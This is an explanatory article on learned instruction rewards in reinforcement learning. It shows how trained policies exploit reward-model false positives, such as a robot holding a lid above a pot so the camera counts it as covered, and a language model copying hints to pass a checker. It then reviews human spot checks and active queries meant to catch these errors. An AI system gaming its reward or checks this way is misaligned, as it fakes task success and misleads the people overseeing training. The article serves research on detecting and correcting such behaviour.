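# Human Spot Checks and Interactive Correction of Learned Instruction Rewards

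## What is a learned instruction reward, and how does training exploit its mistakes?

A learned instruction reward is a score, computed by a trained model, for how well an agent's behaviour fulfils an instruction written in ordinary language. Developers use these scores to train robots, agents in simulated worlds and programs that operate a computer through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and gradually shifts towards those that score higher. A board game's rules determine the score, but an instruction such as "tidy the table" has no such rules, and having a person watch and mark every attempt would soon become the slowest and most expensive part of the project. Developers therefore use a second model to score the attempts.

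That second model makes mistakes, and with enough reinforcement learning against its faulty scores, an agent tends to settle on behaviour that scores well but that anyone watching would mark as a failure. People can catch this by reviewing a sample of the recorded attempts, answering questions about cases the system picks out, or stepping in while the agent acts. Following one instruction through the system shows what these checks are for.

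### The training loop

A robot arm in a kitchen might be trained to follow the instruction "put the lid on the pot". Its policy is a trained rule for choosing each movement based on what its camera shows. Each full attempt, together with its recording, is called an episode. After each episode, a reward model takes the video and the text of the instruction and outputs a numerical score. An update then changes the policy to make movements from high-scoring episodes more likely and movements from low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of episodes. Nothing else in training checks the pot, so whether the lid is on it affects the policy only through the score.

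The simplest kind of reward model is a success classifier, which outputs the probability that the agent has completed the task, or just yes or no. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) built one by training Flamingo, an existing vision-language model (one that takes images or video together with text), to answer questions such as whether the agent had placed the cactus to the left of the sofa. They trained it on recordings in which human raters had marked whether the agent succeeded and at which frame. For their simulated household alone, they used 546,887 recorded attempts. Much later work skips the human labels and uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model to answer such questions.

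A reward model that classifies success can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an episode it accepts even though the robot did not fulfil the instruction. For example, the robot may hold the lid a few centimetres above the pot while the front camera shows a lid over a pot. A false negative is a real success that the model rejects, perhaps because the arm blocks the camera's view of a lid that sits properly on the pot. Precision is the share of accepted episodes that are real successes. In exploitation, also called reward hacking, a policy learns to produce false positives, so its score rises without a matching rise in real success.

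### How a 5% error rate grows

Suppose the reward model for the lid task accepts 90% of real successes and 5% of failures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, is 92.5%, which makes it a good classifier by the usual measure. Du and colleagues report balanced accuracy because one kind of episode can greatly outnumber the other. If successes are rare, a classifier that rejected everything would still score high on plain accuracy.

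Successes are rare early in training. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed. The reward model accepts 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, for a total of 67 episodes. Its precision is 18 out of 67, or 27%, so nearly three quarters of the episodes the update reinforces are failures.

The general formula is short. If *a* is the share of successes that the reward model accepts, *b* the share of failures that it accepts, and *p* the policy's true success rate, then

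precision = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

Precision therefore depends on the policy as much as on the reward model. With the same *a* and *b*, precision is about 95% for a policy that succeeds half the time. At a 2% success rate, reaching 90% precision would require *b* to fall to about 0.2%, so that the reward model accepts only about one failure in 500.

Usually some of the 49 accepted failures share a feature that the policy can reproduce, such as the hovering lid, and each update makes that feature more common. If the failures had nothing in common, reinforcing them would do little more than slow training. Suppose that after further training 500 of the 980 failures are hovering lids, which the reward model accepts 95% of the time. It now accepts 475 hovering lids, 24 of the other 480 failures and the same 18 successes, for a total of 517 accepted episodes and a precision of about 3.5%.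 The average score has risen from 0.067 to 0.517, but the robot still covers the pot in only 20 of 1,000 attempts. The reward model has not changed, but its false positive rate has risen from 5% to 51% because the policy now produces different failures.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with a simulated robot. In Assemble-Nut, a task from the MetaWorld tabletop suite, a robot arm must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The researchers trained a policy using only the yes-or-no outputs of Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, given a generic instruction. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five runs.

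The runs show exploitation, but two details of the set-up limit what can be concluded from them. First, the researchers queried the model at every time step to make the effect easy to see, whereas in their main experiments they queried it once, at the end of the episode. An episode in that suite lasts up to 100 steps, so even a low error rate gives the policy many chances to collect a mistaken reward. Second, on clips cut from demonstrations, the same model with the same instruction accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet in place, but only 0.6% of those in which it was. A policy that had solved the task would have earned almost nothing for it, so the runs do not separate the harm of false positives from the harm of false negatives.

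### Which error does more harm

The distinction matters because most ways of correcting a reward model reduce one error by increasing the other. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that false positives are much worse than false negatives. The agents played long games in which ordinary rewards are scarce: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, a maze of rooms with objects to touch in a set order. The reward models were an older type than the question-answering kind. An encoder turns the video into one list of numbers and the instruction into another, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

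The similarity between behaviour and text is only a rough measure of whether an agent followed an instruction. Scores stayed high when the researchers played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two steps or cut one of them off, even though the behaviour no longer matched the text. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agents received reward for falling off cliffs.

To isolate the two errors from the other faults of a learned model, Huang and colleagues also wrote simulated reward models for Montezuma's Revenge that read the agent's position directly from the game. They combined these with an exploration bonus, a separate reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. With the bonus alone, the agent found the exit in every run. Adding a perfect reward model made it learn somewhat faster. A reward model that also gave small rewards for merely coming near a target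 cut the success rate to 73.3%. One that rewarded later instructions before the agent had carried out the earlier ones cut it to 16.7%. The agent's movements showed that it failed because it kept trying to follow the last instruction, to walk left to the door, without first getting the key.

The researchers treat the agent with only the exploration bonus as the case of complete false negatives, since it received no instruction reward. By that measure, false negatives did very little harm, but the bonus could solve the game on its own. With neither the bonus nor a reward model, the same learning algorithm failed in every run. A robot with no other source of guidance would be in that position if its reward model rejected everything. The second test is also an uneven comparison. In one condition the researchers removed a percentage of the true rewards, and in the other they added rewards a tenth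 of the size at the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false positives did more damage, but a game has far more irrelevant states than true subgoals, so equal percentages do not mean equal numbers of errors.

They also offer a theoretical reason. They treat the reward as an estimate *h*(*s*) of the value of being in situation *s*, and compare it with the true value *V\**(*s*) under the best possible policy. The loss from training on the estimate splits into two parts, one from imperfect learning and one from errors in the estimate. If the estimate is never too high, the second part has an upper bound. If it is too high somewhere, that bound no longer holds, because the policy moves towards the overrated situations, may meet more of them there, and the errors accumulate. This last step describes what can happen, and does not establish that every false positive does more harm than every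 false negative.

Perhaps the most useful result for anyone about to rely on a reward model is that agents can do worse with one even when it tests well. Two of the fine-tuned reward models had a precision of about 98% on test recordings for Crafter, but agents trained with them scored 9.4 and 10.8, compared with 16.8 for the same algorithm without a reward model. The fixed list of instructions probably caused part of that drop, since it included nothing to help an agent under attack by zombies. But agents also did worse with the reward models in Minigrid, where test precision was around 70% and they scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 without a reward model. The test recordings came from expert players, so they did not cover the situations that a learning agent gets into and experts never do.

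Huang and colleagues propose restricting the reward. The agent receives it only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and receives less for any instruction that triggers often. In Minigrid, this raised one reward model's score from 12.4 to 37.5, but an agent with an exploration bonus and no instruction reward reached 55.5. In Crafter, it lowered the score. Survival there requires repeating some actions, such as drinking, and the penalty on frequent rewards reduces the reward for those actions.

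### Scoring errors on real robots

Newer reward models answer questions about video far better than similarity scores do, but their errors are still large enough for a person watching the video to see. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,831 test episodes from 14 types of robot, and a person confirmed the label on each. The labels run from 1 to 5, where 1 means no change relevant to the goal, 4 means the final state misses a single minor requirement, and 5 means it meets all requirements.

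The researchers gave the videos and instructions to 22 vision-language models, the newest from 2025, and measured the average distance between each model's score and the human-verified label. RoboReward 8B, which they had trained for this purpose, had the smallest average error, at 0.665 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had an average error of 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, 0.906. The worst model was off by an average of 1.607 points on a scale that spans only four. An average error of 0.665 could mean that two in three episodes are off by one point, or that fewer are off by more. It also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, which is most of what matters when training a policy.

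The errors also vary a good deal around these averages. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on the recordings from one laboratory and 1.366 on those from another. RoboReward 8B, the best overall, had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot. A developer with a new robot and a new kitchen can't tell in advance which of these figures will apply.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on three different rewards and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials per task.

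| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person marking success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gap between the person and RoboReward 8B is two trials out of 20 on the drawer, which is too few to say much, and five on the monkey. The person answered yes or no while the models gave scores from 1 to 5, so the conditions differed in more than accuracy. Still, the models rank the same on the robot as on the benchmark, and in simulation a reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it.

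Given that correlation, benchmark accuracy may be a safe guide within one setting, but not necessarily in another. Gumbsch and colleagues tried RoboReward 8B in MetaWorld and got no consistent success, whether they used its raw scores, rescaled them or made them binary. They suspect that a model trained on video of real robots transfers poorly to simulated ones.

### Repairing the reward model before training

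Demo2Reward rewrites the instruction given to the vision-language model without changing the model itself. It needs three successful demonstrations for each simulated task and ten for the real robot. From each demonstration, it cuts a series of clips that all start at the beginning, each one frame longer than the last. The shorter clips show the task unfinished and the longest show it finished, so a few recordings yield many labelled failures and successes.

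A second vision-language model then acts as editor. It receives the current instruction, one labelled demonstration, the current error rates and five clips that the reward model got wrong, and it proposes a new wording. The method tests this wording on all the clips and keeps it only if it improves the objective

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate,

where the true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model rejects and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. After 100 such steps the wording is final, and it stays fixed while the policy trains.

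With a weight of 0.01, rejecting one more percentage point of the failures raises the score as much as going from accepting none of the successes to accepting all of them. A wording that makes the reward model reject everything scores 1.00, and a perfect one scores 1.01. Because the search can easily get stuck on a wording that rejects everything, Gumbsch and colleagues ran it ten times for each task, with two different editors, and kept the best result. On the clips used in the search, the reward model's acceptance rates changed as follows in the four tasks for which they give figures.

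| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Stick-Pull (pulling a box with a stick) | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |

The first two rows are good evidence for the claim of Huang and colleagues, from a newer kind of reward model and a different kind of task. In both tasks, the new wording removed every false positive on the clips but increased false negatives, especially with the square nut, where the reward model then rejected 93% of finished clips. The policies trained on the new wordings still did better in both tasks. The other two rows don't test the claim, because both kinds of error fell in Assemble-Nut and Stick-Pull had no false positives to remove.

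In both sets of results, the policies had more than the learned reward to guide them. The policies in these robot experiments also learned from the demonstrations, and the agents in Montezuma's Revenge had an exploration bonus. A reward model that misses most successes does little harm when something else already guides the policy towards the goal, but it might do a lot of harm otherwise.

In MetaWorld, Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% over the generic wording, where even policies trained on true rewards peaked at around 60 to 80%. It was also tested on a physical robot with the task from the start of this section, putting a lid on a pot. The new wording required the lid to rest on the pot, neither tilted nor suspended, with the gripper no longer holding it. The resulting policy did about as well as one trained on a hand-written success criterion, and after about 100 episodes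 its success rate was 20% higher than with the generic wording. The hand-written criterion measured success only indirectly, by testing whether the gripper had come within a few centimetres of a target position, and did not examine the lid.

The rewritten instructions also show the limits of this kind of repair. The original text for the can task required the robot to put the can into "its corresponding container", one of four. The new text accepts a can that sits stably in "a compartment of the container", with the gripper clear of it. Read literally, that includes the wrong compartment. The search could not have penalised this omission, because nobody demonstrates putting the can in the wrong place. In another task, the robot has to close a box with its cover, but one wording produced by the search does not mention the cover. It asks for a box lifted off the table with a green dot visible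 on top. Policies trained on that wording succeeded about as often as the others, so a gap in the text does not always lead to exploitation, though the researchers could not have known beforehand that this one would be harmless.

The failures used in Demo2Reward's search were all the first parts of successful attempts. Most of the failures in RoboReward's training data also came from successful recordings, which were either cut short or paired with an instruction the robot had not been following. The rest were real failures by other policies, none of which had been trained to raise RoboReward's score. Neither collection includes a lid held at a height and angle that make the pot look covered on camera. A policy finds that position after it has already earned some reward for coming close, and by then the reward model's wording or weights are fixed.

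More demonstrations would help with the failures that someone can anticipate. To find the others, a person has to look at what the policy does during training, and in the worst cases a short look is enough. If someone opened ten random accepted episodes from the policy that exploited the reward in the worked example, there would be about a 95% chance that at least nine were failures, and nearly all of those failures would show a lid hanging in the air above a pot.

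## Why show people the episodes that score highest?

A person reviewing the lid task can expect to find more false positives by opening only episodes that the reward model accepted, since rejected episodes can't be false positives. In the worked example, the model accepted 67 of the first 1,000 attempts, including 49 failures. A random 25 of those 67 would contain about 18 false positives on average, compared with about one in a random 25 of all 1,000.

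The difference is larger for a mistake that the policy has just begun to exploit. Suppose nine of the 49 false positives are hovering lids. A random sample of 25 from all the attempts has about a 20% chance of including at least one, compared with about 99% for a random sample of 25 from the accepted attempts.

Training then makes such episodes more common, because each update favours whatever scored well. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured this with a planner, a program that searches for the actions with the highest predicted score. When the planner searched harder, the true return of a simulated running robot (the total of its true rewards) fell from 480 to 262 with a scorer learned from preferences, but rose from 884 to 980 with a perfect scorer. In one failure on another task, a robot arm parked in a previously unvisited corner that the scorer rated highly. Harder search helped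 the arm open a window, however, and it hurt a hopping robot even with a perfect scorer, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed most of the falls.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when false positives take over. They studied language models trained on the verdicts of an automatic checker, but nothing in the mathematics is specific to text. It covers a fixed yes-or-no reward that accepts every real success. Let *q* be the share of accepted episodes that are false positives. Let *g*, *h* and *n* be the directions in which a small change to the policy most increases the log-probability of real successes (*g*), false positives (*h*) and rejected failures (*n*). Then *q* grows exactly when

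(*h* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) + *q*‖*h* − *g*‖² > 0.

The product on the left is positive when a change that favours successes over rejected failures also favours false positives over successes. Bringing the lid closer to the pot could be such a change. The term with *q* is never negative, and for given directions it increases with *q*, so false positives are reinforced more when they already make up much of the accepted behaviour. Moya and colleagues simulated simple one-step decisions, starting training with different values of *q*. When *q* started at 10%, reward and real success both rose. At 30%, real success rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. This is a reason to check episodes early, when the hovering lid is still a small part of what the reward model accepts.

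How far up the ranking a reviewer should look depends on the form of the reward. A common choice is the logarithm of the success probability. A probability of 0.6 then gives a reward of −0.51 and a probability of 0.99 gives −0.01, so a policy can keep increasing its reward by moving from mildly convincing failures to very convincing ones. If every accepted episode gets the same reward, the policy gains nothing by making accepted failures more convincing, and a random selection of accepted episodes should be about as useful to a reviewer as the top ones. The highest-scoring episodes may also be real successes, especially when the reward model is good and the policy has not yet learned to exploit the model's errors.

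### Correcting the reward model without a person

Human labels are expensive, so it would help if the training system could find its own false positives. Moya and colleagues prove that it can't do this from the training record alone. Suppose a hovering lid counts as success in one world but not in another. If the reward model gives the same scores in both, the policy receives the same updates and the training records have the same distribution. A program that reads only those records therefore can't distinguish the two worlds, however long training runs. An automatic method needs further information or an assumption about what counts as success.

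In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) train a success classifier on a user's examples of the finished task, such as photographs of a lid on a pot, and assume that everything the policy does is a failure. Their method, VICE, alternates between two steps. First, the policy runs for a while, and VICE trains the classifier to distinguish the user's examples from the states the policy visited (a state is the situation at one moment, often a single camera image). Then the policy trains to score well on the updated classifier. If the policy discovers that a hovering lid scores well, images of hovering lids become negative examples in the next round and their score falls. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) include VICE in a software package for training real robots, as a remedy for policies that find states that fool the classifier.

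Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, before the policy, on success states and on states that a random policy had visited. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. With the fixed classifier, the robot finished at an average distance of 2.71 from the goal under one form of the reward and 3.93 under another, which was further away than it had started. With VICE, it finished 0.64 and 0.62 away. VICE also did much better when a simulated arm had to push an object to a target (0.09 and 0.11, compared with 0.25 for the fixed classifier), but in a simple maze the gap was small relative to the variation between runs. The fixed classifier was presumably wrong about states that the random policy had never reached.

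VICE assumes that the policy's images show failures, which becomes less true as the policy improves. Once the policy has learned to put the lid on the pot, it produces images of real successes, and VICE still labels them as failures. If these images look like the user's photographs, the same kind of image appears with both labels, and the classifier's output settles somewhere in between. A success that looks unlike any of the photographs appears only with the failure label.

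*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in a system that follows instructions. The agent moves coloured blocks around a small grid, and one task had 990 possible instructions, such as putting a red circle directly north of a blue square. The method, AGILE, trains a single reward model on pairs of an instruction and a state. Correctly matched examples serve as positives. The negatives are states from the policy's replay buffer, each paired with the instruction the policy was following, but AGILE leaves out the highest-scoring pairs because some of them may be real successes.

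The researchers got the best results when they discarded the highest-scoring 75% of examples and used the rest as negatives, which gave a policy that succeeded 99.5% of the time. When they kept more, the policy learned faster at first but started getting worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

AGILE's reward model had a false positive rate of 20% to 50% in the first 20 million steps, yet the policy learned more easily than with the same algorithm and true rewards. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the false positives helped by rewarding the policy for easier things before it could manage the full task. This is some evidence against Huang and colleagues' view that false positives are much worse than false negatives. But AGILE's reward model kept changing as the policy did, so its early mistakes didn't have to last.

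Leaving out the highest-scoring episodes also leaves out the false positives. If both methods were applied to the first 1,000 lid attempts, with each attempt treated as a single item, VICE would label all 1,000 as failures and be wrong about 20 of them. AGILE would drop the 750 highest-scoring attempts, including all 67 that the reward model accepted. It would avoid mislabelling the 18 successes among those 67, but it would learn nothing directly from the 49 false positives and could correct them only if they resembled failures lower in the ranking. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that discarding too much may remove the most informative negative examples.

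Both methods are guessing about the same 67 episodes. A person can settle each of them by watching the recording.

Bahdanau and colleagues used human judgement only after training had finished. In a harder task, where the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes, they inspected the final state of 200 episodes instead of programming a success test. The agent had made the right shape in 58% of them, with 92% success for four blocks and 24% for eight. The researchers did not use these judgements to update the reward model. They had also picked the policy from ten training runs by its score under its own reward model, and a policy that exploits its reward model would score well by that measure.

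### Asking about the highest-scoring image

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, brought a person in during training. They call their basic method RAQ, for reinforcement learning with active queries. A success classifier scores each camera image that the robot collects, and the logarithm of its success probability is the reward. At fixed intervals the system shows a person one image and asks whether the task is complete in it. It chooses the image by

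*k* = arg max over *t* of log *p*(success | *s*ₜ), for all *t* since the last query,

where *s*ₜ is the image at step *t*. In other words, it picks the image that the classifier considers most likely to show success, out of all those collected since it last asked. The person's yes or no goes into the training data with the image, the classifier trains a little further, and the policy continues with the updated reward.

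Singh and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. First, failures are easy to obtain in most tasks, so labeling an image that already looks like a failure adds little. Second, only images with a high predicted probability of success can be false positives, which are what the policy exploits. They report that choosing the images about which the classifier was most uncertain worked less well, but they give no figures.

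Their second method, VICE-RAQ, combines the queries with VICE. As in VICE, the classifier treats all the images in the replay buffer as negatives. At each interval, the system also asks a person whether the top-scoring image shows success. If the person says yes, the image is added to the user's examples of success.

The researchers tested the methods on a real robot arm that learned from camera images alone. For each task, the user supplied 80 images of success. The system queried the user every 250 steps for pushing a mug or shelving a book, and every 500 steps for draping a cloth. The table gives each trained policy's success rate over 10 trials. The plain classifier was trained beforehand and not trained further.

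| Task | Training steps | Human queries | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | about 6,200 (90 minutes) | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | about 25,000 (4 hours) | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book into a gap on a shelf | about 19,000 (3 hours) | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The query counts apply only to VICE-RAQ and RAQ, since the other two methods don't query the person. In each task the person labelled at most about 0.4% of the images, and the only method that succeeded every time in all three tasks used those labels.

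In VICE-RAQ, the person's answer changes the training data only when it is yes. When the person says no, the method adds nothing, because the image is already in the replay buffer and so already counts as a negative. The improvements over plain VICE in this table, from 0% to 100% on the mug and from 60% to 100% on the book, must therefore come from confirmed successes rather than from catching false positives, unless they come from chance differences between training runs.

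Overfitting may explain why a few confirmed successes would matter so much. When VICE has few examples, its classifier tends to recognise those particular images and reject other successes. Fu and colleagues had used 10,000 success images for their simulated pushing task, whereas the mug task started with 80. A confirmed success adds an image of the finished task as the policy actually reaches it, perhaps with the arm or the mug in a position that none of the original images showed. The same image also stays in the replay buffer as a negative, but there it is one of thousands. If classifier training draws equally on the success images and the buffer, a confirmed image would come up about 60 times as often with the right label as with the wrong one by the end of the mug task.

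RAQ is the better test of whether a person's "no" helps because it stores both yes and no answers. It raised success from 0% to 60% on the mug and from 0% to 100% on the cloth. On the book it stayed at 0% after 75 answers, whereas VICE reached 60% with no human answers during training. Singh and colleagues don't report how many of the answers were yes, so even RAQ's results don't separate the benefit of catching false positives from the benefit of confirming successes.

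Ten trials is also a small sample. A policy that succeeds 74% of the time would succeed in all ten about one time in 20. The trials also test a finished policy, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. In simulation, the researchers ran each method five times per task, starting from only 10 success images. RAQ and VICE both varied widely from run to run, while VICE-RAQ was more consistent by the end of training and solved a door-opening task nearly every time. The simulations are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than the robot trials are, particularly for placing VICE-RAQ above the other three.

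The researchers also didn't vary the number of queries. They chose a budget and spread it over the expected length of training, so we can't tell from their results whether five queries would have been enough for the mug, or whether 500 would have made RAQ succeed on the book. They call about 50 queries per run "non-trivial" and think a better selection rule might reduce that number.

### From single images to instructions

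Each robot in these experiments had one task, defined by pictures of the result rather than by an instruction, and each question was about one image. To review an episode under an instruction, a person needs the text and usually the video. A still image may not show whether a lid is resting on the pot or hanging just above it, and it can't show whether the robot followed a specified order, such as opening the drawer before picking up the spoon.

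A reward model may also give generally higher scores for some instructions than for others, for example because a closed drawer is easier to recognise than a tidy table. If the system ranked all episodes together, drawer episodes could take up every query while the policy exploited a mistake about the table. Ranking episodes separately for each instruction would avoid this, but a system with 990 instructions, like Bahdanau and colleagues', would then need 990 labels to check each instruction once.

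The obvious next experiment is to have people review a policy's top-scoring episodes while it trains on a current vision-language reward model, but searches of recent research turned up no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this. Gumbsch and colleagues repair the reward model before training. Lee and colleagues had a person check labels on recorded test episodes, not on the highest-scoring attempts of a policy in training. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), a study of choosing rewards to label when feedback is limited, notes that researchers have not explored this kind of selection much. The 2019 results are therefore a precedent, but how well top-score review works with newer reward models is still unknown.

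In the most similar recent experiment, Moya and colleagues audited the accepted answers of a small language model. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a false positive. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were right. The researchers then repeated the training, but revealed the true labels of some or all accepted answers and used them to push the model away from the errors. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were right, and when they audited a random quarter, 95.2% were.

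This shows that labels on accepted behaviour can reverse exploitation, and that partial coverage can be nearly as good as full coverage. But the conditions were favourable. The hints made the same kind of error possible in every prompt, so the system could learn something about other copied hints from each one that was labelled. The labels came from the task itself and contained no human mistakes. A quarter of all accepted answers is also a far larger share than the 0.4% of images in the robot experiments.

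### Finding errors and estimating their rate

Moya and colleagues audited a random sample of the accepted answers, whereas Singh and colleagues always audited the highest-scoring one. Both methods can find false positives, but a developer can estimate how common they are only from the random sample.

A sample of the top-scoring episodes may make the reward model look much more accurate than it is. In the first 1,000 lid attempts, the model might rank the 18 successes it accepted above all 49 false positives. A reviewer of the top 18 would then find no errors, although the model's precision is 27%.

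Showing people the highest-scoring episodes can also make the reward model look far worse than it is. Suppose a robot never completes the task and its classifier wrongly accepts 1% of images. If we treat the images as independent, a batch of 250 will contain at least one false positive about 92% of the time, and the top-scoring image will then be one of them. A person who is asked about only the top-scoring image in each batch would therefore see an accepted failure nearly every time. This is useful for finding mistakes, but the share of "no" answers is a poor guide to the classifier's false positive rate. A fall in that share also doesn't prove that the classifier has improved, because the policy may have started to succeed more often.

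To estimate precision, a reviewer has to sample accepted episodes at random. This sample still misses false negatives, which are among the rejected episodes. A reviewer who wants to find new kinds of exploitation and also track how common exploitation is therefore has to divide the labels between top-scoring episodes and random ones.

### Near-duplicates and places the policy has not reached

Top-scoring episodes also tend to resemble each other, because a policy that has found a way to score well repeats it. In the later stage of the lid example, 475 of the 517 accepted episodes showed a hovering lid, and a reviewer who opened the 25 with the highest scores might see nothing else. The first few labels would train the reward model to treat a hovering lid as a failure, and the next twenty would mostly repeat that lesson, while the reviewer would miss the 24 accepted failures of other kinds.

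Singh and colleagues' rule limits this repetition by taking one image per interval, which spreads the questions across training. Without it, the 25 highest-scoring images of a whole run might come from a single episode, because images taken a fraction of a second apart are almost identical. In RAQ, the classifier also learns from each answer before the next question, which should lower the score of similar failures. If one label among many isn't enough to do that, the next question may show the same failure.

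Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, found the same lack of variety. Their method, ReQueST, uses a learned model of the environment to generate hypothetical behaviour. One of its rules generates whatever the reward model scores highest, so that the user can reject false positives before any agent tries them. They compared ReQueST with labelling the episodes of a policy that maximised the current reward model, which comes close to reviewing top-scoring episodes. In a car-racing game, that policy's episodes were not diverse and rarely showed the car in unsafe states, and the resulting reward model was less accurate than ReQueST's.

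In a navigation task, the comparison also showed what reviewers miss when they see only episodes that have happened. The agent trained near its goal and seldom went near a trap in the opposite corner. A reward model trained on its episodes wrongly learned to reward going past the goal towards that corner. When the researchers started the agent next to the trap, it never reached the goal. ReQueST had users label made-up positions all over the map, and its reward model had few false positives. The researchers had chosen the starting points to create this gap, and the labels came from simulated users who always answered correctly, so the experiment shows that the problem is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

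To get more variety, Reddy and colleagues suggest adding an episode's predicted reward to a measure of its distance from the episodes a person has already labelled. They used the two rules separately but didn't test the combination. In the lid task, the combined rule would show the reviewer a hovering lid early on and then favour high-scoring episodes that look different, such as a lid leaning against the side of the pot. If distance were weighted too heavily, the reviewer would spend time on odd-looking attempts that already get a low predicted reward.

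## When should the agent ask about uncertain cases instead?

Reviewing top-scoring episodes catches mistakes that already earn the policy a high reward, but it teaches the reward model little about attempts it can't classify. A lid resting half on the rim might get a success probability of 0.5, so a person who reviews only the top-scoring episodes will never label it. Uncertainty sampling, a standard method in machine learning, asks people to label these uncertain cases. Singh and colleagues reported that it worked less well than asking about the highest-scoring image, but it may be better when the reward model still has a lot to learn about the boundary between success and failure.

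### Three measures of uncertainty

The simplest measure is the entropy of the success probability. If the reward model gives an episode a success probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. High entropy marks episodes close to the model's own boundary between success and failure. A developer needs only one reward model to compute it, as long as that model gives a probability. For a vision-language model that answers "true" or "false", the probability can come from the relative strength of the two answers. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) built an open judge of robot videos that works this way. It takes about a quarter of a second per episode on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a system to compute the entropy of every episode.

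A developer who trains several reward models, for example from different random starting weights, can also measure how much they disagree. If model *k* of *K* gives probability *p*ₖ and the average is *p̄*, the disagreement is the variance

*D* = (1/*K*) Σ (*p*ₖ − *p̄*)².

The models tend to disagree more on kinds of episodes that were rare or missing in the training data, because the data did not constrain them to give the same answer.

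Expected information gain measures how much a person's answer should help to tell the models apart:

*I* = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*K*) Σ *H*(*p*ₖ).

Suppose the robot's arm hides the pot and every model gives a probability of 0.5. The entropy of the average is 1 bit, but the information gain is zero, since either answer would fit all the models equally well. Now suppose half the models give 0.97 and the other half 0.03. The average and its entropy are unchanged, but the gain is about 0.81 bits, because either answer would count heavily against half the models. An agent that chooses questions by information gain therefore avoids those the video can't settle, provided the models' probabilities reflect that uncertainty.

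### Twenty labels for a thousand episodes

Suppose the lid-placing robot has made another 1,000 attempts and a person has time to label 20 of them.

| Kind of episode | Number | Success probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that look like successes | 40 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Real successes | 10 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Ambiguous cases | 60 | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| Clear failures | 890 | about 0.02 | about 0.14 |

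Choosing by entropy uses all 20 labels on ambiguous cases and finds none of the look-alikes. It would need more than 60 labels to find the first one. A random sample of 20 from the 50 top-scoring episodes would include 16 look-alikes on average.

The missed look-alikes matter a great deal to training. If the reward is the success probability, they receive about 40% of all the reward in this batch, compared with about 10% for the real successes.

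An ensemble might find the look-alikes if at least one of its members gets them right. Suppose four of five models give them 0.97 and the fifth gives them 0.1, while all five agree about the other episodes. The information gain is then about 0.48 bits for a look-alike and zero for any other episode, so all 20 labels would go to look-alikes. That is better than sampling from the top, which uses about four labels on real successes. If all five models give the look-alikes 0.97, their information gain is also zero, and the rule would not favor them.

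### What the ambiguous cases can teach

Counting the errors found makes entropy look worse than it is, because the look-alikes are probably near-duplicates. Labeling five random cases from the top group would catch four look-alikes on average, and the chance of catching none is about one in 8,400. The other 15 labels could then be used on other cases.

The ambiguous group may also contain most of the successful attempts. If half of those 60 attempts are real successes, they make up 30 of the policy's 40, and each earns only about half the reward of a hovering lid. Reviewing the top-ranked attempts would never correct that. The reward model can also learn from labels on the ambiguous cases how small a gap between lid and rim still counts as failure, and may then lower its scores for hovering lids as well.

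Such labels can also prevent later errors. An ambiguous failure earns about 25 times as much reward as a clear one, so training reinforces it, along with any variation that scores slightly higher. The ambiguous failures in one batch could become the top-scoring failures in a later batch.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to an annotator

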